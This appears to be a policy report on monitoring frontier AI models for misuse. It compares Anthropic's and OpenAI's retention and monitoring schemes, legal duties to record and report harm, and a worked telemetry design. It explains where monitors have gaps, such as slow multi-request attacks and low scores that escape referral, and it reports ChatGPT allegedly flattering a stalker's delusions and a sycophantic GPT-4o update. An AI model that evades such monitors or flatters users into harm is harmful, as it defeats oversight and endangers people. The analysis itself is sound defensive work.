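Keeping text longer catches slower attacks. An attacker who takes one step a week for 12 weeks never has more than five steps inside a 30-day window. Anthropic argues that it needs to store data for a "meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't argue that 30 days is the right number.

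### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that prompts and responses on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 be stored for 30 days, including those from customers with zero data retention agreements. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under this rule, now includes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The rule also applies to customers who reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic keeps text for longer than 30 days if it is investigating misuse or the law requires it.

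Customers could still use older Claude models with zero data retention. To use the new ones, a company had to turn on retention for a separate workspace, which let it keep sensitive work away from the models Anthropic monitored most closely.

Anthropic's employees can't read the stored text by default. If software flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may read it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

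In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule "essential" for catching attacks that span many requests.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that most customers understood the security argument but had difficulty with Anthropic becoming one more company holding their data, because they would have to notify their own customers and change contracts. Many also work under rules about who may read certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person might need to check a flagged conversation, but wanted that person to be one of their own employees.

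OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September and opened it as a public beta in late November. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* explains that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's software can monitor, but they can now store it themselves. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) is therefore only partly right to describe this as Anthropic backing away under pressure from customers.

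Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed less than it seemed. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), observed that no system can detect behaviour over time without keeping something over time. In his view, the companies disagreed about how much original text the provider needs. Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep only the alert.

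### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI began to roll out its system on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by an American consultancy, summarises OpenAI's guide for customers who set it up. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives this sequence:

1. The customer creates storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account and sets it to keep records for 30 days.
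2. OpenAI's classifiers check each request separately, as they did before.
3. If a classifier refers a request for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage. OpenAI keeps an index entry that shows where the record is, but no copy.
4. Automated software examines related requests together.
5. If it finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the type of activity and its severity.
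6. OpenAI decides whether to restrict the customer's access. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

The third step could be a weakness. The classifier may not refer any of the 40 requests in the example, which score 0.2 each. A random sample of 5% would save two of them on average, which might not be enough to reveal a pattern. If OpenAI's threshold for referring requests is much lower than its threshold for blocking them, the system would save many more. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the referral threshold or the sampling rate.

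The technical paper that OpenAI promised for September has appeared. OpenAI's current data terms refer customers to its Appendix A for details of a variant in which OpenAI stores the text itself. In that variant, formerly called Eyes Off, staff may not read the encrypted text unless the law requires it.

Under those terms, a zero retention agreement also guarantees less than it seems to. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after giving written notice, and move that customer to the variant. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep whatever its classifiers flag and have employees read it. OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing as a way to keep offering zero retention, but it can still subject individual customers to much of what Anthropic imposed on all of its customers.

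### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

In Anthropic's system, the customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account and decides who may open them. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities, and for signs of stolen passwords. When it finds either, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the report and investigates.

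On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays inside its environment. Pogorelec reported in November that support for Microsoft's platform was still to come. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage.

Customer-owned storage, customer-held encryption keys and fully automated review are separate options. A company can tell its clients it uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards without turning on all three, so a client who cares about confidentiality should ask which ones the company turned on.

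| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text? | The customer, or OpenAI in one variant | The customer, if it chooses that option |
| Which requests? | Those a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | The customer's traffic over a rolling window |
| Who holds the keys? | The customer, if it uses its own keys | The customer, if it chooses that option |
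| What does the provider receive? | Type of activity and severity | The announcement doesn't specify |
| Who investigates? | The customer | The customer |
| How does an appeal work? | The customer can choose to share text | The announcement describes no procedure |

The fourth row matters most when the customer is dishonest. Suppose criminals set up a consulting firm and get access to a powerful model. If only the firm receives the alert, the criminals will be the ones investigating it. OpenAI at least learns that the account has a serious problem and can cut it off. Anthropic's enforcement rules still apply to the firm, but Anthropic did not explain in its announcement whether a Safety Case can lead to a suspension.

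The customer is the right recipient for alerts caused by stolen passwords. A bank can check whether its own employee sent the requests, which neither provider could easily do, and it has a strong reason to act quickly. Cases where an honest customer looks guilty are harder. If a security testing company's work triggers an alert to OpenAI for severe hacking, OpenAI can't see the signed permission from the owner of the computers. The testing company may have to choose between showing OpenAI a client's confidential documents and losing access to the model.

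Someone also has to read the alerts, and Help Net Security warns regulated firms that they must now provide the staff to do it. A large bank already has a security team for this work, but a small software company may not. Even a dedicated team can fail to respond to an alert, as Target's did.

### Proving that nobody reads the text

The monitoring software has to read the text to analyse it, so encryption alone cannot keep the text secret from a provider that controls the software. Customers have to trust that the provider runs only the program it described. Gogia considers verifying this the hard part of OpenAI's design.

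Confidential computing is a partial solution. A processor runs the program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner can't normally read. Before releasing the encryption key, the customer's system requests a signed fingerprint of the program from the processor, a check called remote attestation. If the fingerprint doesn't match the version the customer approved, the customer can withhold the key.

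*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that can perform this check on Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips that companies can already buy. The prototype runs language models privately, but a provider would still have to build the safety monitoring on top of it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such methods give stronger guarantees than written policies. Tetali also lists remaining problems, including appeals and software updates.

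Attestation alone isn't enough when a provider updates the monitoring program. If the provider adds a new type of alert for requests about company mergers, the processor will correctly report the new program's fingerprint, but the customer can't tell from the fingerprint whether to accept the program. Someone has to examine every update, and few customers have staff who could do it. An independent auditor could examine each version once for all customers.

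### What remained before the new systems were ready

Anthropic announced its new system in September, before customers could use it. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, and it later added Fable 5.2. The offer covered a company's own internal applications, although some products built on Claude could extend it to their business customers.

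Anthropic's classifiers still checked each request as it arrived, its enforcement rules still applied, and it could withdraw the offer in response to misuse. Under its ordinary zero retention agreements, Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy, and it presumably did so here. It could therefore have noticed 300 failed attempts at the same forbidden request, but it would have had little chance of finding 40 requests that didn't trigger the classifiers and whose purpose was clear only when they were read together.

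In August Anthropic called storing the text essential, but by September it was letting some customers go without it for months. The risk may have been acceptable, since Anthropic chose the customers and excluded most products open to the public. But a stolen employee password works on an internal application too, and Anthropic had named stolen passwords as one reason for its rule. The exception suggests that Anthropic considered the 30-day rule valuable but not essential for every customer, at least for a while.

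### Less storage, more blocking

A provider that can't review a request later has to decide about it immediately. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily restrict access for customers who use its models for security work if their traffic looks suspicious often enough, whether or not they have zero data retention. For customers with zero data retention, it also adds checks that can stop a single request, sometimes partway through the answer.

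A security testing company that asks for zero retention to protect its clients may get more of the interruptions it wanted to avoid. OpenAI admits that its checks sometimes flag legitimate research. If it stored the text, it could let a doubtful request through and review it later alongside the requests around it. Without the text, it has only one chance to act, so it makes sense to block more.

If deployers send OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI can restrict one person instead of the whole organisation. The identifier can be a code that means nothing outside the deployer's own records, so sending it reveals little about the user.

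OpenAI must keep some record of suspicious requests from zero retention customers, because otherwise it couldn't tell when those customers had passed its thresholds. Zero retention therefore restricts the storage of text more than the storage of safety telemetry. A provider could do the same for customers who turn off blocking, by keeping the telemetry and deleting the text.

A hospital with zero retention can also keep its own records. OpenAI's moderation interface only scores text and stores nothing for abuse monitoring, so the hospital could use it to check its own responses without giving up zero retention.

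Anthropic's new system won't do this work for the hospital because it looks for serious misuse such as hacking, not bad answers to patients. A hospital could have Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on and its content filter off, and still not know how often patients got bad answers.

Some customers get less monitoring even though they never asked for secrecy. OpenAI requires customers who store data in Britain or Japan to use zero retention or a similar arrangement called modified abuse monitoring. As a result, OpenAI's abuse logs leave out most of the text from a British company that only wanted to keep its data in the country.

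Some data can stay on OpenAI's computers even with zero retention on. OpenAI may keep an encrypted form of a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, and files that a customer uploads can remain until someone deletes them. A company that has promised its clients zero retention needs to check whether each feature it uses stores data.

### The case against keeping the text

Lawyers, doctors and banks may breach a duty of confidentiality by letting another company read a client's documents, even if no harm follows. A client who tells a lawyer about a crime relies on that duty when deciding what to say, and some clients will say less if they believe a model provider might read their words.

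Stored text can also leak. A law firm that sends 10,000 requests a day and keeps them for 30 days always has about 300,000 requests in storage, including drafts and questions that would never have reached its ordinary files. An attacker who broke into a provider's central store could get the secrets of many firms at once. Moving the text into customers' own accounts removes that single target but creates many smaller ones, and some customers will guard theirs badly, so it is still safest not to store the text at all.

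People may later want to use the text for something other than safety. A court can order a company to hand over what it has, and a company's new owners can change its policies. Anthropic has promised never to train on business customers' data without explicit permission, and Pogorelec reports that the company won't use data from the new system to train its classifiers either. These promises are useful, but customers don't need to rely on them if the provider never had their text.

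Human review of flagged conversations mostly exposes the private conversations of innocent people, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose misuse occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, and the software flags 90% of those cases and 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 9 of the 10 real cases and about 1,000 innocent conversations, so more than 99% of the conversations reviewers read would be innocent.

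Anthropic's unalterable access log helps after a reviewer has looked at a conversation improperly, if somebody checks the log. It shows who opened a conversation and when, but not whether they had a good reason. If only the company checks the log, it has little incentive to publicise what it finds. Eligible customers can get access logs from Anthropic, which is better because they have more reason to complain.

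When customers store the records themselves, an employer may hold a month of its employees' questions to a model, including questions about their health or how to report a manager for fraud. Keeping these records from the provider does not protect employees from their employer. Companies should limit access to the security staff who handle alerts and forbid other uses in writing, and someone outside the security team should check that the team complies.

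These objections are reasons to keep only what each purpose requires. They apply fully to a provider that stores every prompt so that its employees can investigate, and much less to one that keeps only a count of high scores, without any text. For a model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers, it seems reasonable to keep encrypted text for a month if normally only software reads it. Keeping that text would be hard to justify for an older model that mostly drafts letters, when the insurer can keep the letters itself.

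### Models that the provider can't see

When a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer receives no prompts or scores and may not know that the company exists. A provider that installs a commercial model on a customer's premises without a connection back knows the customer's name, but it also receives no prompts or scores. Neither the developer nor the provider can search for patterns across requests or cut off an account.

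Customers can switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors, which limits how strict a provider can be. If a bank switched to avoid having its text stored, the provider would also lose the checks on the bank's individual requests. A system that most banks will accept may catch more misuse than a stricter one that drives them away. Attackers have even more reason to switch, so the rules of a few providers can't stop determined attackers for long once open-weight models are good enough to help with an attack.

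Honest deployers are in a much better position. A hospital that runs its own model can also run its own classifier without sending patients' text off-site. A provider that licenses a model for use on the hospital's servers could ask for total counts without any text, as the FDA does in Sentinel, though it would have to trust the hospital's figures.

Faults in the model itself are harder to deal with. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it has no list of the clinics that downloaded the old one. A clinic that doesn't hear about the correction could keep using the faulty model for years.

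## Legal duties to record, look and report

In December 2026, a deployer in the US or the EU can usually turn off both blocking and scoring without breaking the law. The laws that might prevent this impose three separate duties: to keep records, look for harm and report it. Suppose the insurer's model keeps writing letters that blame robbery victims. A duty to keep records would require the insurer to save the letters, a duty to look would require it to check them, and a duty to report would require it to tell an authority once it knew that a letter had seriously harmed someone.

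A company that must report harm but doesn't have to look for it may be better off not knowing. The insurer has nothing to report if it never checks its letters, but if it does, it may have to write reports, answer a regulator's questions and defend itself in court.

### Child sexual abuse material

US law on child sexual abuse material creates this incentive most clearly. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires online services to report apparent material "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. The reports go to a national clearinghouse, and the company must then store the reported material securely for a year, according to PolicyRisk. But the U.S. Code does not require a company to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for the material.

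This gap exists for a constitutional reason. American courts can treat a search that the government compels as a government search, which usually needs a warrant. If the law required companies to scan, defendants could ask judges to exclude any evidence from the scans.

The fines apply only to companies that know about this material and fail to report it, so a company that never looks for it pays nothing. As of January 2026, the U.S. Code set the maximum fine for a first "knowing and willful" failure to report at $850,000 for a service with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one. The maximum was $150,000 in the U.S. Code (2022), before Congress raised it.

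Large companies look for child sexual abuse material even though the law doesn't require them to. OpenAI, for example, runs a classifier and must by law report what it finds. It therefore keeps images flagged as possible abuse material for manual review and reporting, even for customers with zero data retention.

Companies have unusually good reasons to look for this kind of harm. Software can cheaply match known images, and companies don't want a reputation for tolerating them. The U.S. Code also protects a company from most lawsuits over its reports, unless the company acted with malice, recklessness or intentional misconduct. A clinic deciding whether to look for dangerous answers from its assistant has no such protection, and if it doesn't look, its patients may never find out.

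A duty to report can also produce too many reports. NCMEC, the clearinghouse, received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and contained nothing investigators could act on. Amazon had scanned billions of pieces of public content before using them to train models, and it reported 1,098,047 possible matches. Human reviewers later judged 99.6% of these matches to be false alarms and confirmed 4,376.

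According to MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material in AI Training*, an NCMEC official said that other large companies that scanned their training data made only "a handful of reports" between them. The reporting form had a single checkbox for generative AI. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, complained that outsiders couldn't tell what Amazon meant by ticking it. Outsiders could easily have assumed that Amazon's customers were making abuse images on a huge scale.

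The law makes it safer for a company to send a doubtful report than to withhold it, and the clearinghouse has to sort through the doubtful reports. A law requiring deployers to report every high harm score would cause the same problem, so any such duty should begin only after a person has confirmed the harm.

### What drug and device makers must do

Drug and device makers' reporting deadlines also start when they learn of a harm, but the law makes it much harder for them to avoid learning of it. A US drug maker must report a reaction that is serious and missing from the drug's label within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. It must also promptly review information about side effects from any source, including medical journals, have written procedures for collecting and assessing that information, and keep its records for ten years.

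A US device maker usually has 30 days to report an event, counted from when any employee learns of it, so managers can't delay a report by staying uninformed. The maker also needs a system for handling complaints and deciding which ones it must report.

Under similar rules, the claims handler who quietly fixed a bad letter would have had to tell someone, and the insurer would have had to decide whether to report it. Bad letters that nobody noticed would still have gone unreported.

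The FDA can also order a drug maker to study a drug after approval, but only if it first decides that neither voluntary reports nor its active surveillance system will be enough to assess a suspected risk. The order creates a full duty to look for harm, though it covers only one drug and one risk at a time.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains all three duties, but most apply only to high-risk systems and have not yet taken effect. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI medical devices that need outside certification. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

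The Act also uses two of this report's terms differently. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's model and sells it under its own name is normally the "provider" of that AI system, and the organisation that uses it is the "deployer". The table therefore calls them the maker and the user.

| Provision | Main duty | Status in December 2026 | Would it cover a chatbot with its filter off? |
|---|---|---|---|
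| Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if it is high-risk |
| Articles 19 and 26 | Makers and users keep logs for at least six months, and users monitor the system | Same dates | Only if it is high-risk |
| Article 72 | Makers collect and analyse data after sale | No practical effect until those dates | Only if it is high-risk |
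| Article 73 | Makers report serious incidents | No practical effect until those dates | Only if it is high-risk |
| Article 55 | Companies behind the most capable models track, document and report serious incidents | In force | Yes, if it uses such a model, but the duty falls on the model's provider |
| Article 5, new bans | Nobody may market AI that makes certain sexual images, unless it has adequate safeguards | In force since 2 December 2026 | Only if it can make such images |

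The insurer, the fiction site and the moderation firm are probably not high-risk. A crisis service might be, if its model sorts emergency calls by urgency.

Article 12 doesn't clearly require harm scoring, even for a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help to identify risks and support monitoring, but it doesn't mention harm scores, so a maker could argue that recording the time of each request and any errors is enough. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires makers to keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives users the same retention duty and requires them to monitor the system and immediately tell its maker about any serious incident they identify.

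Article 72 comes closest to a duty to look. Standard Intelligence's *Post-Market Monitoring* describes it as requiring makers to collect and analyse data "actively and systematically" for as long as the system is in use. A maker that turned off scoring and waited for complaints would struggle to argue that it was doing this. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the July amendments dropped a proposed single compulsory template for monitoring, but that makers must still have a monitoring system and a monitoring plan. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance.

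The deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* match those in the EU's medical device rules. A maker has at most 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The period starts when the maker or, where applicable, the user becomes aware of the incident.

The amendments did not formally postpone Articles 72 and 73, but the two articles have nothing to cover yet because no system officially counts as high-risk until the classification rules start. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt from the high-risk rules until their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities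 must comply by August 2030.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, companies behind general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission could enforce it from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the voluntary code must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

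A death that a chatbot helped to cause can be a serious incident whether or not the filter was on. Suppose a European clinic turns off its filter and the assistant gives a patient fatal advice. If the model's provider learns of the death, it must report it. But Article 55 doesn't require the clinic to tell the provider, and one death is unlikely to show up in abuse monitoring.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the information pointing to an incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten before a provider hears that anything went wrong. The Commission therefore wants providers to track and document relevant information continuously, before any incident. This is a strong official argument for safety telemetry, but not a rule that providers must score every request.

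The newest bans, which affect filters most directly, cover realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. A company may not market an AI system that foreseeably produces either unless it has reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or hears about. The regulation lists content filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. A fiction site that offers its own image generator could break this rule by turning off all its safeguards, and an observe-only mode alone would not be enough to comply because the rule requires prevention.

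Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has also been able to order some companies to keep data it needs to check compliance. The Office mainly supervises products whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. Such an order can stop a company from deleting a filter's scores, but it doesn't help if the filter never produced any.

### California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". They have 15 days from discovering one, or 24 hours if someone could soon die, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. Its reporting duty applies to every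 frontier developer, and the largest must also publish and follow safety frameworks, according to Davis Polk. Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Neither law would do much about an unfiltered chatbot. The incidents they cover include model theft that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which California defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encouraged one person's suicide would normally fall outside these definitions. The duties also fall on the model's developer, not the company that turned off the filter.

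Both states also have a narrower law on companion chatbots that requires more. New York's requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect users' suicidal thoughts, so an operator that turned off all detection of self-harm would probably break it. California's requires a plan for preventing suicide and self-harm content and, from July 2027, a yearly count of how often the operator referred users to crisis services. These laws show that a legislature can require companies to look for some harms without making them search for everything. But they cover only chatbots that people use for companionship, so they would not apply to the insurer's letters or the hospital's discharge summaries.

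### Laws that limit monitoring

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. The GDPR also limits how long the company may keep the data. A clinic that wants to know how often its assistant gives dangerous answers could justify scoring all the responses and having someone read a small sample of them, but it would struggle to justify storing every patient's conversations for years in case they prove useful.

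The GDPR can still apply to a record after its text is deleted. For example, a self-harm score of 0.95 attached to a patient's account is still personal data and probably health data, which has stricter protection. A daily total with no accounts attached usually isn't personal data, unless it is so small that someone could work out who it describes.

The AI Act doesn't override these rules. The July amendments let companies process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. An insurer might check this way whether its letters treat claimants from one ethnic group more harshly, but it would have to delete the data after correcting the problem. The amendments contain no similar permission for finding dangerous answers. To look for those, a clinic can probably rely on the GDPR's exception for providing and managing health care, but a general chatbot company would have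 more trouble finding a legal basis.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, forbids governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what their users send or store. A fiction site that publishes users' stories is an intermediary for those stories, so a law that made it score all of them would probably conflict with this ban. A law that required scores only for a model's responses would be less likely to conflict, because no user wrote them. Responses are also what the clinic and the insurer most need to check.

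A company can still choose to monitor despite the ban. Under the same Act, an intermediary doesn't lose its protection from liability just for looking for illegal content in good faith. But it can lose that protection if it finds illegal content and fails to remove it promptly, so it still has some reason not to look.

### When a company's own flags become evidence

Lawyers may advise a deployer not to keep scores because an injured person could use them to show that the deployer knew about a danger. Two lawsuits against OpenAI show that this worry is realistic. In the Raine case, the family relies on hundreds of self-harm flags that OpenAI's software put on their son's messages.

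The other case began in April 2026, when a woman suing as Jane Doe accused OpenAI of feeding the delusions of a man who stalked her. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes her allegation that ChatGPT rated him a "level 10 in sanity" when he asked whether he needed help. In August 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*, the lawsuit alleges that an employee reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although the titles of his conversations included "Violence list expansion".

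The *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligence, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, among other things. Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to someone who the giver knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The August flag is useful evidence for such a claim. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give the man's chat logs to the woman's lawyers, but did not decide whether the company was liable.

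The flag matters so much because a person allegedly reviewed it and made a bad decision. Without it, the woman could still have used the chat logs and her claim that OpenAI ignored other warnings. A company that never looks can still be liable under negligence law for what it should have known. If a clinic turned off scoring that it could easily have kept, a patient's lawyer would ask why, and a jury would react badly if the clinic said it hadn't wanted to know.

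Records can also help the company. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that the family quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. A deployer that kept a short written reason for each decision could show that it handled flags sensibly. It must not start deleting scores once it expects a lawsuit, because American courts can punish a party for destroying evidence, though they are much less likely to punish it for never having created the scores.

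The lawyers' advice may be sound for a small deployer with nobody to read its scores, because it would be collecting evidence against itself without making anyone safer. Lawmakers could change this by adapting a 2005 US law that lets hospitals analyse their mistakes confidentially. In most cases, hospitals don't have to give the analysis to a patient's lawyer, but the patient's medical records remain available to the court. A similar law for AI could protect a deployer's honest account of what went wrong while leaving the transcripts and scores open to the people who were hurt.

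## A worked design for monitoring with blocking off

Suppose a provider lets 2,000 deployers turn blocking off, and together they send 10 million requests a day. The provider wants to know how much serious harm gets through without keeping anyone's text. The system below is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The record

For every request, the provider's software saves one short record:

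| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48210377 | Lets the deployer find the text, if it kept a copy |
| Time | 12 May, 14:00–15:00 | Shows when a problem began |
| Account code | K7Q2 | Groups one deployer's requests without naming it |
| Versions | Model 4.1, classifier 9 | Shows whether the model or the classifier changed |
| Filter setting | Violence: observe only | Shows what the filter could detect and block |
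| Scoring status | Scored | Separates a low score from a missing one |
| Prompt scores | Violence 0.7, self-harm 0.0 | Describe what the user sent |
| Response scores | Violence 0.6, self-harm 0.0 | Describe what the model wrote |

The record contains no prompt or response. At 200 bytes per record, six months of data would take up about 360 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

The scoring status needs its own field because software can easily turn a missing score into a zero. The sample response in Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* explicitly rates harmless text as "safe", so a program can distinguish it from text that the filter never checked. Google's samples are less clear, since a Python program prints some missing severity scores as "None" while a similar Go program prints 0, probably because Go fills in missing numbers with zeros.

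### Who sees the records

| Who | What they see | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's reviewer | Every record from its own product, and any text it saved | Six months |
| The provider's monitoring team | Daily totals for each account code, and single records during a review | Two years for totals, six months for records |
| The provider's enforcement staff | The deployer's name and the reason for the case | Until the case closes |
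| The public | Totals and coverage for all deployers together | Permanently |

Six months is long enough to cover the shop worker's complaint, which reached the insurer after four months. Only a few people at the provider have the list that matches codes to names, so other employees who browse the totals can't tell which company is the crisis service.

Four events start a review:

- A response gets a high score in a product that the public uses.
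- A deployer's rate of high scores passes the threshold for repeated checks.
- Coverage falls below 95%.
- Somebody complains.

### Coverage and the filter setting

Suppose a hospital's tool has 120 high self-harm scores in April and none in May. The tool may have improved, someone may have set the filter to Off, the classifier may have crashed, or a new classifier version may score the same text lower. Each would produce a count of zero, so the provider needs the setting, status and version fields to tell them apart.

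A deployer that turns blocking off will record more harmful responses, even if scoring never stops and its users and model stay the same. When the filter blocks a prompt, the model doesn't write a response, so there is nothing to score.

Every count should appear next to its coverage, which is the share of requests the classifier scored. The total number of requests should come from the billing system, because a crashed classifier can't count the requests it missed. If a deployer made 100,000 requests and has no high scores, that is reassuring at 100% coverage. At 40% coverage, the other 60,000 requests were never scored and could include harmful ones. At 0%, the count is meaningless because no requests were scored.

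*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software for running probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal calculations instead of its text. The operator chooses whether each probe can stop a response or only observe, so a crisis service could turn off blocking and keep the probe running. If an observing probe falls behind, the software by default discards the oldest waiting data and counts the loss. This avoids delaying the response, but the service would lose the most data when it had the most callers, so the requests with missing data may not be typical.

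Coverage can also depend on how a deployer connects to the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes monitoring for agents that go beyond what their users asked, but this monitoring doesn't cover Astra in the Chat Completions interface. A deployer that used only that interface would get no alerts even if its agent did this. The provider should therefore report coverage separately for each interface and category, and by hour for products where timing matters.

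### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 100 of the day's 10 million requests are seriously harmful. As in the earlier example of human review, the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest (its false positive rate). That makes 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of its flags are correct (its positive predictive value). If each flag takes three minutes to check, the provider needs about 63 reviewers working eight hours a day.

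A second classifier can check what the first one flags. If it also catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, 81 harmful and about 100 harmless requests remain. Of these remaining flags, 45% are right, and checking them all takes nine hours a day in total. But the system misses 19 harmful requests instead of 10. The second classifier also has to run before the provider deletes the text, because the record doesn't include it.

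| | Harmful | Harmless | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| Flagged by one classifier | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both, with independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Flagged by both, if the second wrongly flags 14% of the first's false alarms | 81 | 1,400 | 5% |
| Flagged by both, with identical errors | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The 45% depends on the two classifiers making independent errors, so that the second is no more likely to flag a harmless request the first wrongly flagged than any other harmless request. This is rarely true. The first classifier's false alarms include texts such as the psychiatrist's "no self-injury intentions", which many classifiers would wrongly flag.

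Such text can be harder to classify correctly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google researchers Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier of requests for hacking help. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of harmless security questions, which included requests to explain a famous breach. If the second classifier also wrongly flagged 14% of the first one's false alarms, about 1,400 would remain and only 5% of the flags would be correct.

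One advantage of similar errors is that the second classifier should catch more than 90% of the harmful requests that the first catches, because those are probably the more obvious ones.

A provider can reduce the overlap by combining different kinds of classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared classifiers on attempts to get information about weapons out of a model. The scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less than the scores of two text classifiers, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. But the comparison used attacks, so it doesn't show whether a probe and a text classifier also share fewer false alarms on harmless requests.

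### Published error rates and costs

Published results suggest that a 0.1% false positive rate is realistic for ordinary traffic, but that 45% is too optimistic for the two-stage system.

Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations and needed 23.7% more computing. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system's two-stage successor needs only about 1% more. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor on live traffic in a "shadow deployment", which normally means scoring traffic without acting on the scores. The first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

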